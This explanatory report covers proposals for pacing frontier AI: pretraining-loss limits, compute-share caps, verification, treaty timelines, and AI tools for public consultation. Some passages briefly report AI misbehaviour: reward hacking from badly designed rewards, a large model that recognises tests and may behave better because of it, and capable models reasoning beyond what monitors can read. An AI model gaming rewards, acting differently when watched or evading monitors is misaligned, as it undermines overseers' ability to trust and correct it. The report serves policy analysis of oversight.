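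One advantage of loss is that it doesn't reach a ceiling as quickly as ordinary benchmarks do. Another is that a company can measure it before reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which the model practises tasks and gets rewards for doing them well. A limit based on loss would therefore apply before a model learns to act as an agent.

Kaplan's main objection is that loss measures none of a model's gains in that second stage. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the essay, gives the figures for four OpenAI models. The ability score is Anthropic's index of many benchmarks.

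| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against losses below 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

Companies could also cheat easily. A developer can change the last part of pretraining so that the loss looks worse while the finished model stays just as good. Making a model look worse on an index of useful abilities is harder, because the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

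Kaplan still worries that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models trained with much more reinforcement learning. Anthropic runs thousands of practice environments for this stage, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to chase scores. In automated tests of four recent Claude models, misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest, which suggests that a stronger pretrained model is easier to align. But the largest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved better. Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. He also concedes that, as OpenAI researchers have found, models with lower loss can do more without writing out reasoning that monitors could read.

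He would keep loss as an early warning and add ability scores, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved people remain. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, also wants to watch how much of the development work AI does and whether monitoring improves. This combination of measures is harder to game than a single number but also harder to turn into a rule, because somebody has to decide what happens when the measures disagree. By 8 December, the two companies agreed on measuring but not on the limit, according to Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026).

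OpenAI's and Anthropic's loss figures aren't directly comparable. OpenAI measured its models on text from its own code, where GPT-6.2 Astra scores 0.761, while Anthropic's latest model scores 0.237 on a different scale. A shared limit would need a shared test text, and an auditor would have to keep that text out of every developer's training data.

### When to stop

Under Pachocki's plan, each company would promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models reached a particular milestone. This resembles an automatic trading halt in a stock market, except that people would have to show they are ready before work resumed.

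The trigger has to leave enough time to act. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. GPT-6.2 Astra and an unreleased OpenAI model from November differ by 0.029, so a gap of that size takes

at the old pace: 0.029 ÷ 0.022 ≈ 1.3 years

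at the new pace: 0.029 ÷ 0.156 ≈ 0.19 years, or about ten weeks

METR's outside assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. If evaluators had started only when a model crossed one limit, the company could have reached the next limit before they finished. Loss probably exaggerates the speedup, though, because gains in ability scores have not accelerated nearly as much.

Evaluators who already work inside a company could respond sooner. Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI has promised to do the same. Kaplan also supports a cooling-off period of some days after a company trains a new internal model, before its researchers may use it to develop better AI. This would be a simple safeguard while nobody yet knows what the model can do.

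### Checking that companies comply

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee their agents, and how they divide up their computing power. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose slowing AI development by limiting the share of computing power that companies use to improve capabilities. Companies would gradually shift computing power to safety research and serving customers, and an independent auditor would check each company's account of how it uses its computing power. In their example, a company starts with 64 per cent on capabilities research. They estimate that capping this share at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay by about a year the point at which AI progress becomes self-reinforcing.

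This avoids some of the trouble with measuring a single training run, because the cap also limits the experiments that lead to better algorithms. But companies would have a reason to relabel capabilities work as something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, suggest counting doubtful cases as capabilities work, since wrongly restricting a harmless project does less damage than missing one that speeds up AI. The simplest definition would count everything a company does, which would prevent disputes about what counts but would also restrict the company's safety research.

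Checking foreign laboratories is harder if good models need little compute. Inspectors could look for large data centres, which use a lot of electricity. An H100 chip running at about 40 per cent of its top speed does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, so a training run of 100 days would need about

for 10²⁶ operations: 29,000 chips

for 10²⁵ operations: 2,900 chips

A government could hide the smaller cluster much more easily. For this reason, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, calls Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for most proposed international agreements. Another user replied that Anthropic's statement covers "most" of its models, so the largest may still have taken more than 10²⁶. Inventing the methods also takes far more computing than using them once, so inspectors could still detect a large research programme, but they might miss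 a country that copied somebody else's methods.

### How long an agreement would take

Precedents give a rough idea of how long each step would take. The estimates in the last column are guesses that assume governments treat the matter as urgent.

| Step | Nearest precedent | Rough estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on a measure | Anthropic answered OpenAI's proposal in 12 days, without agreeing to it | 3 to 6 months |
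| Choose a trigger | The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models took just over 9 months | 3 to 9 months |
| Set up verification | METR's study of one company took 11 weeks | 6 to 12 months |
| Pass a national law | The EU's postponement took 250 days and the original AI Act 39 months | 8 months to 3 years |
| Agree with a rival state | The New START nuclear treaty took 21 months from the first talks to entering into force | 2 years or more |

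Some steps can overlap, so American companies could probably have a voluntary scheme running within a year. A treaty would take longer. The United States and Russia had been inspecting each other's missiles for decades before they negotiated New START, while nobody has inspected a foreign AI laboratory. METR estimates that Anthropic has recently been improving its models at twice its earlier pace. If that continues, Anthropic would make as much progress during two years of talks as it would have made in four years at the old pace.

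The slow step may be deciding to begin. Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (The Star, 2026) reports that Trump refused to cooperate on safety despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, so no date for a treaty is in sight. The incident hotline is a modest start because one government could use it to tell the other about an accident, but neither can use it to check what the other is building.

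### Objections to a slowdown

The signatories say that competition keeps any company or country from slowing down alone. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma. Each company would prefer that everybody slowed down, but each gains by going faster whatever the others do. Frequent audits would weaken that incentive. If auditors check every three months and the other companies resume as soon as one cheats, the cheating company gains a lead of about three months at most, which may not be worth the damage to its reputation. Without audits, its lead could grow until it released something.

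A company can also take small steps without waiting for the others. Anthropic said it would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks while it works on security and alignment. That is a real disadvantage in a close race. But the delay applies only to pretraining, and by Kaplan's own argument, limiting pretraining can push effort into reinforcement learning.

Rivals abroad might not slow down even if American companies did. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, signed the statement but commented that pacing works only if it is international, and that pacing done badly could make things worse. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) replies that a slowdown in America would slow China too, because Chinese companies train on the output of American models and would have weaker American methods to steal. That is plausible while China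 is behind, but the effect would shrink as Chinese companies caught up.

How much this matters depends on how long the slowdown has to last. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, thinks good choices can make the risks very small. If he is right, a lead of a year or two could be enough. He opposes a full pause, partly because an authoritarian state might then build powerful AI first. His outline for a law includes risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks researchers need many years, far longer than America's lead over China. A purely American slowdown would then end too early. He would pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and resume slowly if negotiations failed. Even Larsen and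 Dean expect that the year gained by their cap will not be enough unless governments use it to arrange something more durable.

Slowing AI also delays its benefits. If AI would eventually cure a disease that kills a million people a year, a year's delay would mean a million more deaths. Amodei writes in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, but he still concludes that risk prevention needs time to catch up. Rao argues more hopefully in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (2026) that slow development is smoother and so ends up faster. That would be true if slowing down prevented an accident that led governments to ban the technology for years, but nobody knows how likely such an accident is.

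Larsen and Dean's plan would reduce what people lose from a slowdown by making existing models more available. In their example, cutting capabilities research to about a fifth of a company's computing raises the share for customers from 19 to 51 per cent. Doctors and scientists could get more use from today's models while they waited for better ones.

The executives who signed could also act on their worry by slowing down their own companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic is winning the race Amodei complains about and preparing to sell shares to the public, and argues that the industry shouldn't regulate itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that a company trying to lead on safety by having the best models encourages others to race as well. The executives' best answer is that one company's pause may only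 change who is in front, but they should still design limits, open their companies to inspection and promise to slow down if their rivals do. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote beside his signature that laboratories should start designing such mechanisms before the government gets involved.

### Faster public decisions with AI

The other remedy is to use AI to speed people up. The best-known experiment is the "Habermas Machine", named after a German philosopher of public debate. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published it in 2024 as *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. More than 5,000 people in Britain considered divisive political questions in small groups.

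Each group member wrote an opinion. A language model drafted several statements for the group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The program chose the statement with the best predicted support, the members criticised it, and the language model revised it. Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of a human mediator 56 per cent of the time, and their views moved closer together. The margin was modest, and the human mediators were other participants, not professionals. The members never spoke to each other, and the system didn't check whether their claims were true. The result was still useful because good mediators are scarce and a program can serve thousands of groups at once.

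The local government in Bowling Green, Kentucky, tried something similar on a larger scale in early 2025, when it asked residents what they wanted for the area over the next 25 years. In about a month, nearly 8,000 people suggested some 4,000 ideas and cast more than a million votes. Google's AI tools helped sort the results. More than half the ideas had the support of over 80 per cent of those who voted on them. But people who disliked the project could stay away, and it is easier for residents to agree that a town needs more doctors than to agree on who should pay for them.

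The British government built a program called Consult to sort replies to public consultations. In 2025 it sorted more than 50,000 responses about the water industry in about two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. Officials had earlier tried it on about 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures and got nearly the same results as people working by hand. Sorting replies this way could save weeks, but ministers must still choose a policy and Parliament must pass a law.

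People also have to accept the result. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed a representative sample of Germans and found them less willing to join a discussion run by AI than one run by people, and more likely to expect it to go badly. A government that saves a month by using an AI mediator could face an equal delay if the losing side rejects the process.

These tools mostly speed up the observing and orienting stages of the decision loop. They would help with a law on pacing if legislators were struggling to read thousands of pages of evidence. They would do much less about Trump's refusal to cooperate with China, because a summary can't make him willing to negotiate.

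### Who checks the tools

The 22 hours of checking on the water consultation come to about 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts can't have reread them all. Sampling can make a short check worthwhile. If a program has misfiled at least 1 per cent of 50,000 responses, an official who reads 300 of them at random has a 95 per cent chance of finding a mistake:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

At two minutes each, that takes ten hours. But random samples often miss rare errors. If the program drops 25 letters from people with an unusual disease, the same sample has only a 14 per cent chance of including one. An official who cares about small groups has to search for them deliberately, and publishing the original responses would let those groups check for themselves.

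Checking is harder when the subject is AI. A regulator might use a company's model to read that company's safety reports because it can't get through them in time otherwise. Even a model with no hidden aims could repeat the favourable view of the company that it learned in training. The regulator could plant known errors in some of the reports and count how many the model finds, or give the same documents to models from two companies and have staff read the passages on which they disagree. Comparing the models would still miss any mistakes they share, and shared mistakes are quite possible if the models learned from much of the same text.
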